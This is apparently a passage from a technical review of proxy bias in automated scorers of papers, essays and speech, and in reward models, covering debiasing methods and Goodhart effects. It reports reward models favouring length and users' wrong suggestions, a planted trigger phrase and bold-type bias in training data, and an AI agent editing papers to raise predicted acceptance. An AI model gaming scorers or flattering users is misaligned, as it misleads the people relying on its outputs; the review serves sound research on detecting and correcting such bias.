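
The department averages could also suggest a difference between ChatGPT and REF assessors that isn't there. Suppose both gave every article the same score, and both scored men's articles slightly higher than women's within the same department. The department's average would hide the assessors' preference, so the whole gap would appear to come from ChatGPT. Kousha and Thelwall have reason for caution because an earlier study with the actual REF scores found that judging articles by citations slightly favoured women, whereas their new analysis found higher citation rates for men in 21 of the 34 fields.

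Among articles with a single author, however, women gained more in nine of the ten arts and humanities fields, though none of the differences was significant. The social sciences showed no clear pattern. So there is reasonable evidence of a small difference favouring male first authors in health, science and engineering, but little evidence about its cause.

### Whether good presentation deserves a reward

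People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about whether a scorer should reward polish. Only some authors can pay an editor or ask a native speaker for help.

Those who say yes can argue that communication is part of research. Reviewers cannot check a proof they cannot follow, and an unclear paper takes everyone longer to read. Unequal access does not make a criterion irrelevant. Access to laboratories and good supervision is also unequal, but journals still judge the experiments. Similarly, Loukina and colleagues note that test developers do not expect every group to have the same average mark, because educational resources are unequally distributed. An English test that hid the effects of poor schooling would mislead the universities that rely on it.

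Polish is also useful evidence of quality, so a venue that ignores it would publish slightly weaker papers. Among papers from the majority, those that the case A model accepts have an average quality of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those that the model using M alone accepts.

Those who say no can reply that bad writing is much easier to fix than bad experiments. A copy editor can fix it after acceptance, so rejecting a paper for its writing discards sound research to save a small expense. Rewarding good writing also partly rewards having money. And the group faces a higher standard under the case A model, since its accepted papers have an average quality of 1.18, compared with 0.96 for the majority's. Readers gain a little on average, while authors with good work and rough English are harmed.

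The skills that count as writing ability may also change as tools improve. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani suggest that writing tests might one day stop measuring spelling and give everyone a spelling corrector. They cite an experiment in which trained raters gave essays higher marks after someone had corrected the spelling, and the weaker essays gained more. But automatic correctors work better on essays that are already good, so giving everyone the same tool would not necessarily help the people who need it most.

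A developer could keep the accuracy and remove the disadvantage by telling the model who belongs to the group and adding 0.29 to their scores. The case A model would then accept 25% of the group's papers, and their average quality would match that of the majority's accepted papers. But identical papers by a group member and a majority member would get different scores. Many people would call that unfair, and the law may forbid it.

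Separating the reward for polish from its use as evidence resolves part of the dispute. Someone who thinks polish deserves credit can defend the 0.20 weight that the case B reviewers give it, but not the other 0.23 in the model's weight, which is there only because the model measures quality poorly. On this view, the right acceptance rate for the group is the reviewers' 19%. Someone who thinks polish deserves no credit would say 25%, so the model's 11% is too low on either view.

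## Removing proxies from the training data

Once a counterfactual test shows that a scorer rewards a proxy, the developer can change the training data and retrain the scorer. The developer can delete the proxy from every paper, or balance the data by choosing papers so that the proxy has the same distribution at every label. The developer can also add edited copies of papers in which the proxy changes and the label stays the same.

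In the running example, deleting polish means fitting the scorer with only M, the noisy measure of quality, as input. With the unbiased labels of case A, this lowers the score's correlation with quality from 0.76 to 0.71 and raises the less polished group's acceptance rate from 15% to 25%, the same as the majority's.

Developers can only measure the scorer's correlation with the labels, which exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by deleting a proxy if the labels are biased. In case B, where reviewers give polish a weight of 0.20, deleting it lowers the correlation with the labels from 0.82 to 0.69, but the correlation with quality only from 0.74 to 0.71. Much of the apparent loss occurs because the scorer can no longer predict the reviewers' bias.

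Balancing gives the same result as deletion in case A, because polish no longer predicts the label. In case B, balancing leaves some weight on polish. Reviewers gave credit for polish, so among papers with equal labels, the polished ones are slightly weaker in substance, and the scorer has to give that credit too in order to reproduce the labels. It ends up giving polish a quarter as much weight as substance, as the reviewers did.

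Adding edited copies to the training data removes this remainder too. If every paper gets a copy with the opposite polish (−1 for +1) and the same label, polish has no correlation with the label or with M, and its weight is zero in both cases. If the copies had random polish instead, the weight in case A would fall only from 0.29 to 0.13, because the originals still contain the correlation.

| Training data | Weight on polish divided by weight on M | Correlation with quality | Share of the group accepted |
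|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, unchanged | 0.67 | 0.76 | 15% |
| Case A, polish deleted, balanced or reversed in copies | 0 | 0.71 | 25% |
| Case B, unchanged | 1.25 | 0.74 | 11% |
| Case B, balanced | 0.25 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Case B, polish deleted or reversed in copies | 0 | 0.71 | 25% |

### How PaperScorer's developers cleaned their papers

Accepted and rejected papers often reach the public in different forms. After acceptance, authors upload a final, camera-ready version that shows their names and often thanks funders or links to code. Rejected papers usually stay in the anonymous review format.

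Konan and colleagues checked earlier collections for such differences. In one used for the AI Scientist, a system that automates research, all accepted papers showed author names, compared with 0.6% of rejected ones. In the 2024 part of a collection made for DeepReview, a model that writes reviews, 78.7% of accepted papers and 41.2% of rejected ones still contained raw typesetting code. If that part had equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, accepting every file with leftover code would be right 69% of the time, about as often as PaperScorer is on ICLR papers.

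Their own pipeline closes these leaks one at a time:

| Step | Leak it closes |
|---|---|
| Use the last anonymous version of each ICLR paper | Names and final formatting that only accepted papers have |
| Recompile arXiv sources in the venue's review format | The same difference among preprints |
| Strip names, affiliations, acknowledgements and code links | Clues to the authors, and signs of a finished paper |
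| Remove page headers | Notices that a paper is published or under review |
| Remove the references and everything after them | Authors' citations of their own work |
| Leave out ICLR 2024 | Layout differences that survived cleaning |
| Take equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers from each ICLR year or arXiv venue | Credit for always rejecting, and the year or venue as a clue |

In the ICLR years they kept, none of the identity clues they checked appeared in more than 2% of accepted or rejected papers.

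Leaks can be hard to remove from existing data. For ICLR 2024, the only public versions of the accepted papers were the camera-ready ones, which identified their authors. Konan and colleagues deleted the identifying text and painted the same areas of the page images white, but the image model remained suspiciously accurate. The blank author block still took up space, so the introduction started at a different height in accepted papers than in rejected ones.

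A developer who downloaded the papers today would have the same problem with the 2026 papers as with the 2024 ones. Alharbi found that the public file of an accepted 2026 paper is the camera-ready version, and recovered only 16 of the reviewed versions from the Internet Archive. Konan and colleagues avoided this problem by downloading their 2026 papers during the discussion period, before the final versions appeared.

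Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers also changed how the models made decisions. The text model trained on ICLR papers at the conference's real acceptance rate correctly recognised accepted papers 34.5 percentage points less often than rejected ones. Balanced training cut the gap to 6.6 points, but it required discarding about 15,000 of some 40,000 submissions.

### Whether the remaining differences are content

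Balancing the number of accepted and rejected papers does not remove other differences between the two groups. After cleaning, accepted papers were still longer and had more figures and citations. Konan and colleagues attribute this to "differences in content rather than artifact mismatches", and describe their task as predicting decisions from content alone.

As the paper claims, its processing probably did not create these differences. But the ICLR files include revisions that authors made during discussion with reviewers. Some of these revisions are in coloured text, which may itself reveal how much the authors did in response. The accepted papers' arXiv sources were uploaded after review, and recompiling them changes their format but not their wording, so these papers may include improvements that the rejected ones never received.

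The "implied rejects" on arXiv are also uncertain. Their authors may never have submitted them to the venue, or may have changed a title so much that it no longer matched the one in the proceedings. Some of the difference between the two classes could then reflect whether authors finished a paper or abandoned it.

Papers can differ in content without differing in quality. Konan and colleagues had an AI agent edit 30 accepted papers, one section at a time, without changing any numerical results. PaperScorer's text model had given each paper a 45–50% chance of acceptance. The edits raised this by about 4 to 6 points, depending on the section, which was enough to turn many of the predicted rejections into acceptances. These gains are the largest seen over several rounds of editing, so chance inflates them, and some edits moved evidence from tables into the text. Still, they suggest that the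 score depends partly on presentation, so the content left in the file includes more than the research itself.

### Why deleted features come back

Deleting a proxy works only if the remaining features do not carry the same information. Suppose the case A developer deletes polish but keeps the file size from the earlier example, which correlates with polish at 0.8. Least squares gives file size a weight of 0.22. The less polished group also has smaller files, so it loses 0.17 points, compared with 0.29 before the deletion, and the scorer accepts 18% of its papers. With five such features whose errors are independent, the group loses 0.25 points and the scorer accepts 16% of its papers, almost as few as before the deletion.

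In PaperScorer's data, cutting everything after the references usually removes the appendices, but the main text still mentions them. Those mentions predict acceptance, so they likely still act as a proxy.

Deleting authors' names from papers leaves much else that identifies them. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on the text of papers and the names in their bibliographies. The network attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in collections with up to 2,000 authors. Removing the references takes away one of the network's two sources, but the text still reveals the topic. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), reviewers at a software engineering conference explained their guesses about who wrote anonymous papers. The topic was mentioned in 75 responses, and earlier work, data or code in 31.

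Language models can also use the topic to identify an author. When Gloire and Mitra drew the four wrong candidates from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the true author 84% of the time, compared with 36% for a random shortlist of that size. It did much worse with candidates from the same field. But a scorer may not need to identify the exact author if the topic suggests a well-known laboratory.

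Dialect is even harder to remove, because it is in every sentence. In the essays that Fan and Yun used, second-language writers made nearly three times as many grammatical errors as native speakers. Removing the writers' names doesn't change that difference, and removing the errors would mean rewriting the essays.

Deleting a proxy can also reduce accuracy when the remaining features contain no noise. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a small example. The true label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the label is 2. Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

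Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and ignores z₂. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which amounts to 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is close to 2, including the spurious feature s gives z₂ almost the right weight, even though the training data contained no information about that weight. If α is −2, including s makes predictions worse. Deleting a spurious feature can therefore harm one group and help another, depending on which features vary within each.

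The problem arises when a model has more features than examples, which is common in text scoring. Khani and Liang prove that it can occur even with balanced data, and they show that deleting one spurious feature can increase reliance on others. When they removed hair colour as a feature from a network that detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities, the network became more sensitive to earrings.

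### The limits of balancing and edited copies

Even when each feature is balanced across labels, combinations of features can still predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good". Balancing every pair would require each phrase to appear with both labels, which would leave the model nothing to learn. Developers of a paper scorer should therefore balance a few features that tests have shown to matter, and expect other proxies to remain.

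Balancing may not help even for the chosen feature. *When More is Less* (2023) combined medical data from two hospitals and equalised how common a disease was in each, so that the hospital no longer predicted the disease. This often, but not always, improved accuracy for the worst-served group. The benefit was more consistent when the dataset stayed the same size, which suggests that discarding data caused some of the failures.

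Reweighting training examples keeps all of them but may leave the shortcut in place. When Fan and Yun counted each second-language essay about 6.5 times in training, the gap at high marks shrank by only 8.7%. Training on pairs of native and second-language essays with nearly equal marks reduced the gap by 39.9% and slightly improved agreement with human marks. This method assumes that equal marks mean equal quality, which is doubtful here because the essays came from two collections.

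Edited copies avoid that assumption because both versions contain the same work. Developers of reward models already use them, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) do in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The edits have to cover the whole range of the feature. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the example of a model that should judge how helpful a product review is regardless of its tone. If an editor rewrites each review only in the most likely alternative tone, the model may still treat a neutral version differently. Similarly, copies of a paper with every hedge removed would not teach a scorer how to treat moderate hedging.

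### An attempt to break the link between length and score

Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, tried to make an essay scorer rely more on content. They used ASAP, a standard collection of American school essays, and TOEFL essays. Marks correlated with length at 0.70 on average in ASAP and at 0.59 in the TOEFL essays.

Jeon and Strube began by making length easier for the scorer to use. Their network produced a list of numbers for each word and averaged the lists, which largely hides an essay's length. When they instead divided the sum of the lists by the average essay length for the topic, longer essays got larger totals. On ASAP, agreement with human marks rose from 0.736 to 0.766 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, matching much more complicated networks. On TOEFL, accuracy barely changed (64.2% to 64.0%). Jeon and Strube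 conclude that length may explain part of other networks' success on ASAP. But about 70% of the improvement came from the one topic of the eight where length was least closely related to marks.

They then added three numbers measuring how far an essay's word frequencies were from those of essays with low, medium and high marks. Agreement on ASAP rose to 0.772, and accuracy on TOEFL rose to 66.9%. A version built on XLNet, a pretrained language model, reached 0.786 on ASAP and 72.8% on TOEFL.

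These gains in predicting marks do not show that the scorer relied less on length. Jeon and Strube added the content measure to the network that already used length, and they did not report how the new scores correlated with length. The content measure probably also depends on length, because a short essay leaves out many words that appear in good essays. A direct test would compare the scores' correlation with length before and after the measure was added, then add empty sentences to the same essays and check whether the scores change.

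Recent language models do not necessarily have this problem. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and length on a newer version of ASAP, but attributed the models' errors mainly to strictness rather than overreliance on length. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested small models without training them on marks. In eleven of twelve set-ups, their scores fell relative to human marks as essays got longer. A rule that used only length agreed with the human marks better than any of the models did.

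## Training methods that reduce reliance on proxies

If a scorer still rewards a proxy after the training data has been cleaned, its developer can change the training method or correct the scores afterwards. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on reward models, and mostly on length, because people often prefer longer answers and length is easy to measure.

Reward models usually learn by minimising the preference loss, which compares the rewards r of the chosen and rejected answers:

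−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d)

If the answer people chose scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives that choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

### Subtracting the proxy from the score

The simplest correction leaves the model unchanged and replaces its score r with r − αL, where L is the answer's length and α is a constant. It needs only the scores and the lengths, but α is hard to choose. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*ODIN*, 2024) point out that the relationship between reward and length keeps changing while a language model trains, so no single value of α removes it throughout training.

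A developer can also estimate how the average reward varies with length and subtract that trend from the rewards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a related regression adjustment to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model judges other models' answers. The adjustment raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

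Subtracting the whole trend treats all of it as bias, which can be a serious mistake. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested several corrections on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part of the benchmark, and the worse answer has it in the hard part. The table shows how often one reward model, FsfairX, preferred the better answer.

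| Correction | Easy part | Hard part | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Correcting the model with the fitted trend reversed its bias. It became much more accurate when the worse answer had the elaborate style, and its overall accuracy was unchanged.

### How much of the correlation to remove

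The running example shows why this happens. In case A, where reviewers judge quality alone, the scorer computes 0.43M + 0.29S. Its scores rise by 0.50 for each unit of polish, partly because M also tends to rise with polish. Subtracting this fitted trend leaves 0.43M − 0.21S. The new scores have no correlation with polish, but an author who polishes a paper now loses points.

| Scorer in case A | Correlation with polish | Weight on polish divided by weight on M | Correlation with quality | Share of the less polished group accepted |
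|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 15% |
| Same correlation with polish as the labels | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 20% |
| No direct reward for polish | 0.35 | 0 | 0.71 | 25% |
| No correlation with polish | 0 | −0.50 | 0.57 | 38% |

Training a scorer to have zero correlation with a proxy is a mistake whenever the proxy correlates with quality. Better papers are more polished, so even a scorer that does not use polish has a correlation of 0.35 with it. To stop rewarding polish, the developer should subtract 0.29S, the effect measured by a counterfactual test. Subtracting the full trend between score and polish makes the scorer less accurate than M alone and favours the group with less polished papers, even though its papers are no better than the majority's.

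*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) subtracts the length trend from language models' uncertainty scores but keeps the part that reflects how quality itself varies with length. The same correction for polish would change nothing in case A, since quality and the scores both rise by 0.50 for each unit of polish. In case B, where reviewers also reward polish, the scores rise by 0.60, so the correction would subtract 0.10S. This suits a developer who accepts polish as evidence of quality and wants to remove only the reviewers' bias. However, the developer needs a sample with trustworthy quality scores to estimate how quality varies with polish.

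### Giving the proxy its own output

A product of experts uses a second, weak model to absorb the proxy during training. The weak model can use little except length. Training multiplies the probabilities from the two models and rescales them, which is equivalent to adding their rewards:

−log σ(d_main + d_weak)

Each d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The weak model accounts for the preferences that length can explain, so the main model gets a weaker training signal to rely on length. The developer then discards the weak model.

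The method assumes that the weak model learns only the proxy. But length also carries information about quality, so the main model can be over-corrected. In case A, a weak model trained first on polish alone would predict 0.50S. Fitting the main model to the remainder by least squares would then give 0.43M − 0.21S again. If both models train together and both can use polish, the loss does not determine how they split the weight of 0.29.

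Chen, Zhu and colleagues settle this by adding a term to the loss. Their method, ODIN, has one model with two outputs, a quality reward r_Q and a length reward r_L. It applies the preference loss to their sum and adds

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where ρ is the ordinary correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this pushes the quality reward towards zero correlation with length and the length reward towards a correlation of 1. Only the quality reward is then used to train the language model.

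The researchers compared methods by plotting how often a judge preferred the trained models' answers against the length of those answers. A length penalty improved this trade-off, and ODIN improved it more. The developer still has to specify the proxy, and the target is still zero correlation with it, so over-correction remains a risk.

### Teaching the model what quality is

The edited copies in the previous section change a proxy and keep the label, whereas *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Crome, that changes the quality of an answer. Crome uses a language model to list what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite an answer to make one of these better or worse. The improved version becomes the chosen answer in a new training pair.

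An improved answer may also be longer, so these pairs could teach the model to reward length. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question, for which both are useless, and labels them a tie. With d as the difference in reward, the loss for a tie is

−½(log σ(d) + log σ(−d))

which is smallest when d is zero. The developer does not have to name any proxy, but the language model has to know what quality consists of and be able to change one part of it without disturbing the others.

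Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferences, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the edits. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. For a reward model built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Crome's lead over RRM came mostly from questions about safety (84.1% against 73.1%). Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

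They also tested the models on answers changed in ways that should not matter, such as by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When the models compared two answers directly, Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower on these answers than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome was more accurate than RRM on both benchmarks, but most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

### Removing the proxy from the representation

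A reward model internally represents an answer as a long list of numbers and computes the reward from those numbers. If they contain no information about the answer's length, the reward cannot depend on length.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a small classifier to tell from the representations of two answers which one is longer. The reward model's loss is the preference loss plus λ times an estimate of the information the classifier can find. For a batch of pairs, the estimate is

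average of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the representation of pair i, bᵢ indicates which answer is longer, and q is the classifier's probability. The second average uses the labels of all pairs in the batch, so the difference measures how much a pair's own representation helps predict its label. The method, called DIR, can remove nonlinear relationships that a correlation penalty would miss, but it requires a proxy label for every pair.

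Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, then used those reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting language models on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Reward model or correction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training with a reward model | 62.8% |
| Published Skywork reward model | 63.3% |
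| Product of experts | 63.1% |
| Length penalty | 61.4% |
| DIR | 66.2% |

DIR did best, but 2.6 of its 3.4 points of improvement over the starting model came from one trivia benchmark, TriviaQA. It reduced length bias modestly. The correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench was 0.53 with ordinary training and 0.47 with DIR.

The evidence is clearer for a bias that the researchers planted. They added a small number of training pairs in which the chosen answer differed from the rejected one only in having bold type. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold versions 89% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51%. Here the right target is 50%, because both versions have the same content.

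Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the proxy. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into a "causal" part, from which it computes the reward, and a "non-causal" part. The training objective is

preference loss + compression + reconstruction − λ × (adversary's loss)

The compression terms limit how much information each part can carry, and the reconstruction term makes the two parts together preserve the original representation. The adversary is a small model trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

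This objective does not require the model to treat length as non-causal. If length predicts people's choices, the adversarial term pushes it out of the non-causal part, and it may end up in the part that sets the reward. Ng and colleagues identified this problem with any proxy that every rater shares.

CausalRM still did better in experiments than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in a collection of dialogues. On test dialogues containing the phrase, an ordinary reward model trained on this altered data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. For CausalRM, the difference was 1.7 points. On mathematics problems, a language model trained with CausalRM averaged 74.0% correct, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best competing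 method. The dialogue results show that CausalRM relied less on one planted phrase, but they do not guarantee that it will find a proxy that nobody has planted.

### Adjusting a model that is already trained

Some corrections change a model's internal representation without retraining it. Shinoda and colleagues measured five stylistic features, including length and exclamation marks, in 500 examples and looked for neurons whose activity correlated with these features. When the model scored new answers, they set these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median activity.

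The adjustment avoided the large trade-offs of a fitted trend but had little effect. FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. On RewardBench, its accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose from 77.9% to 78.0%.

Fein and colleagues remove a direction instead of individual neurons. They average a model's representations of long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the difference to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the representation of a new answer, the corrected representation is

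h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, the correction removes everything that lies along p. The developer has to name the proxy and supply contrasting examples, but doesn't need to retrain anything.

They tested this on the same five reward models in which they had found the penalty for hedging:

| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
| Length | Reduced, including in models that penalised long answers |
| Penalty for hedging | Reduced in all five models |
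| Position of an answer in a list | Significantly reduced in three models |
| Agreement with the user | No reduction without a cost to correct agreement or other performance |
| Style of particular language models | Judged too complex for this correction |

The length correction raised the reward models' average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when they picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics question. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, it lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%.

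On questions that reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they favoured the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The correction could not remove this preference without also removing useful information, because the same direction carries that information when the user is right.

The strength of a correction also has to suit the model. Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models preferred a statement of high confidence when they had the right answer. For one model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 1.5 times as strong reduced it to 0.01. For another model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

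### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one proxy can shift a language model's training towards others. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training then produces new answers, in which the proxies may occur in different combinations.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose length and confident wording correlate at −0.5 in a language model's answers, perhaps because short answers leave less room for hedges. Both features have a standard deviation of 1 and follow a joint normal distribution, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Standard training also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Adding a length penalty of strength λ then changes the average of any feature by

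−(λ/β) × cov(feature, length)

With λ/β = 1, average length falls by 1 and confident wording rises by 0.5, although the reward for confidence is unchanged. If the starting model's longer answers tended to be more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, the same penalty would make its answers less confident. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the language model as well as the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a leading reward model and three strengths of length penalty, running each four times. Without a penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

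| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The correction did not change the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions or its tendency to give in when a user disagreed. A developer who checked only length and accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

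The length penalty did harm in the experiment, but exactly how is unclear. The rise in confidence fits the researchers' explanation, but it is small. Training the model to write less could also have lowered accuracy directly, since a short answer may leave out useful intermediate steps. Testing a penalty that shortens answers while holding confidence fixed would help distinguish between these explanations.

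They also re-tested the fitted length trend on five reward models. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's questions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But some questions need longer answers than others, and a reward model is used to compare answers to the same question. Within questions, the correlation became negative for all four of the newer models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. A paper scorer could have the same problem if its developer fitted one length trend to theoretical and experimental papers together.

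Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on a fixed set of answers, even one that includes every answer's true quality, can always distinguish a successful correction from over-correction or a shift to another bias. They show that changing only the starting language model, while keeping the test answers and the reward model the same, can produce all three outcomes.

One team reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the team's own re-tests. Another twelve reported better answers after training but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the trained model's answers. The published evidence therefore cannot establish that the corrections worked as intended, though some may have.

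The researchers recommend using the corrected reward either to train at least two different language models or to select among their answers, and measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their correctness. A new bias could still appear in a feature that nobody measured.

### Speech, essays and papers

The closest test on a scorer trained on human marks comes from spoken English. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, trained models to mark learners' answers and minimised

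−ρ(score, human mark) + λρ(score, word count)

where ρ is the rank correlation. The developer has to name the proxy but only needs to be able to count it, so the method works even if the model takes in raw text or sound. It could be applied to papers with little change.

The correlation with word count was 0.66 for human marks and 0.87 for the uncorrected text model's scores. Raising λ to about 0.13 lowered the model's correlation to the human level, with accuracy that the researchers describe as competitive. Larger values reduced both the correlation and the accuracy more sharply. A similar model that used sound matched the human correlation with speaking time, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

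Human marks correlated with word count at 0.66, and the text model's scores did so at 0.87. This gap does not establish that the model gave length more weight than the marks justified, although Gao and colleagues interpret it as over-reliance on length. The model's scores correlated with human marks at 0.76, so even a well-calibrated scorer would show a correlation with word count of about 0.66/0.76, or 0.87.

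Reducing that weight may still make sense if speakers can gain marks by talking longer. However, the researchers measured correlations and did not test whether the corrected model gives a higher score to a speaker who repeats the same sentences.

A length penalty would be a mistake for some essay scorers, such as the small language models in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, which already gave longer essays too little credit relative to human marks. *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that adding altered essays to the training data made several neural scorers more robust to such alterations. This is evidence for training on altered essays, but not for methods that split or edit a representation.

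None of these experiments used research papers. A developer could pair papers from the same conference that received clearly different ratings and train on those pairs with the same losses. Crome would be harder to adapt. A language model can make a short answer wrong by changing one fact, but weakening a paper's evidence consistently means changing its methods, results and conclusions, and a specialist would have to check the altered paper. Crome also pairs answers with unrelated questions, a step that has no obvious equivalent for papers.

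Length is hard to remove as a proxy when scoring papers, because extra pages may contain extra experiments. A method that removes all information about length could also remove information about those experiments. Citation counts, figures and appendices pose the same problem.

### Choosing a method

| Is the proxy known? | What the developer can change | Suitable method | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
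| Yes | Only the scores | Subtract the effect found in a counterfactual test | Repeat the test on new papers, separately for each subject |
| Yes | The model's internal numbers, without retraining | Remove a direction or adjust neurons | Try several strengths, and compare accuracy and the counterfactual effect |
| Yes | Training | Penalise the proxy's correlation with the score, or its information in the representation, down to a chosen target | Run counterfactual tests on this proxy and on others that go with it |
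| No | Training | Train on pairs that differ in quality, or try splitting the representation | Search the new scorer for proxies, then test them with edited papers |
| No | Only the scores | None yet; search for the proxy first | Confirm each suspect with a counterfactual test before correcting it |

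## What happens when writers adapt to the scorer

The tests and corrections described so far assume that next year's papers will resemble this year's. But authors can learn what a scorer rewards, as a language model does when developers train it against a reward model. New tools can also make polish so easy to produce that it no longer shows that an author took care. Either way, the proxy appears without the quality that used to accompany it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards depend on it.

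### Why a valid proxy decays

In case A of the running example, the scorer computes 0.43M + 0.29S, with weights suited to papers in which polish (S) correlates with quality at 0.50. The table shows what happens when that correlation changes and the developer either keeps the old weights or retrains the scorer on accurate new labels.

| Correlation between polish and quality | Score's correlation with quality, old weights | The same after retraining | New weight on polish |
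|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (as in training) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | −0.16 |

A scorer that uses only M, the noisy measure of quality, stays at 0.71 in every row. The old weights do worse than that once the correlation between polish and quality falls below 0.28, even though polish is still some evidence of quality at that point.

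Retraining restores most of the accuracy, but only if the new labels reflect quality. If reviewers still give credit for polish out of habit, the scorer will relearn the old rule. In the last row, retraining also causes the scorer to take points off good papers for being well written.

The effect depends on who adapts. Suppose a new tool raises any paper's polish by two standard deviations. If every author uses it, the ranking stays the same, but all scores rise by 0.57, and a cutoff that used to pass 25% of papers now passes 53%. If a random half of authors use it, the score's correlation with quality falls to 0.71, and polish no longer improves the score's accuracy. If authors use it only on the weaker half of papers, polish and quality correlate at −0.27, and the score's correlation with quality drops to 0.55.

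A tool that makes polishing easy also helps authors whose papers the scorer used to underrate. If the tool brings the less polished group up to the majority's level of polish, the case A scorer accepts 25% of the group's papers instead of 15%.

### Complex writing and language models

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fluent academic prose took almost no effort to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether complex writing still went with good research after this change. They used preprints posted since 2023, with about 178,000 from arXiv, 59,000 from the biology site bioRxiv and 32,000 from SSRN, which covers social science and law. They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, reversing its sign so that longer sentences and longer words count as more complex.

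To detect abstracts written with a language model's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the originals and the rewrites. They classed a later abstract as assisted if its word use matched that of the rewrites closely enough.

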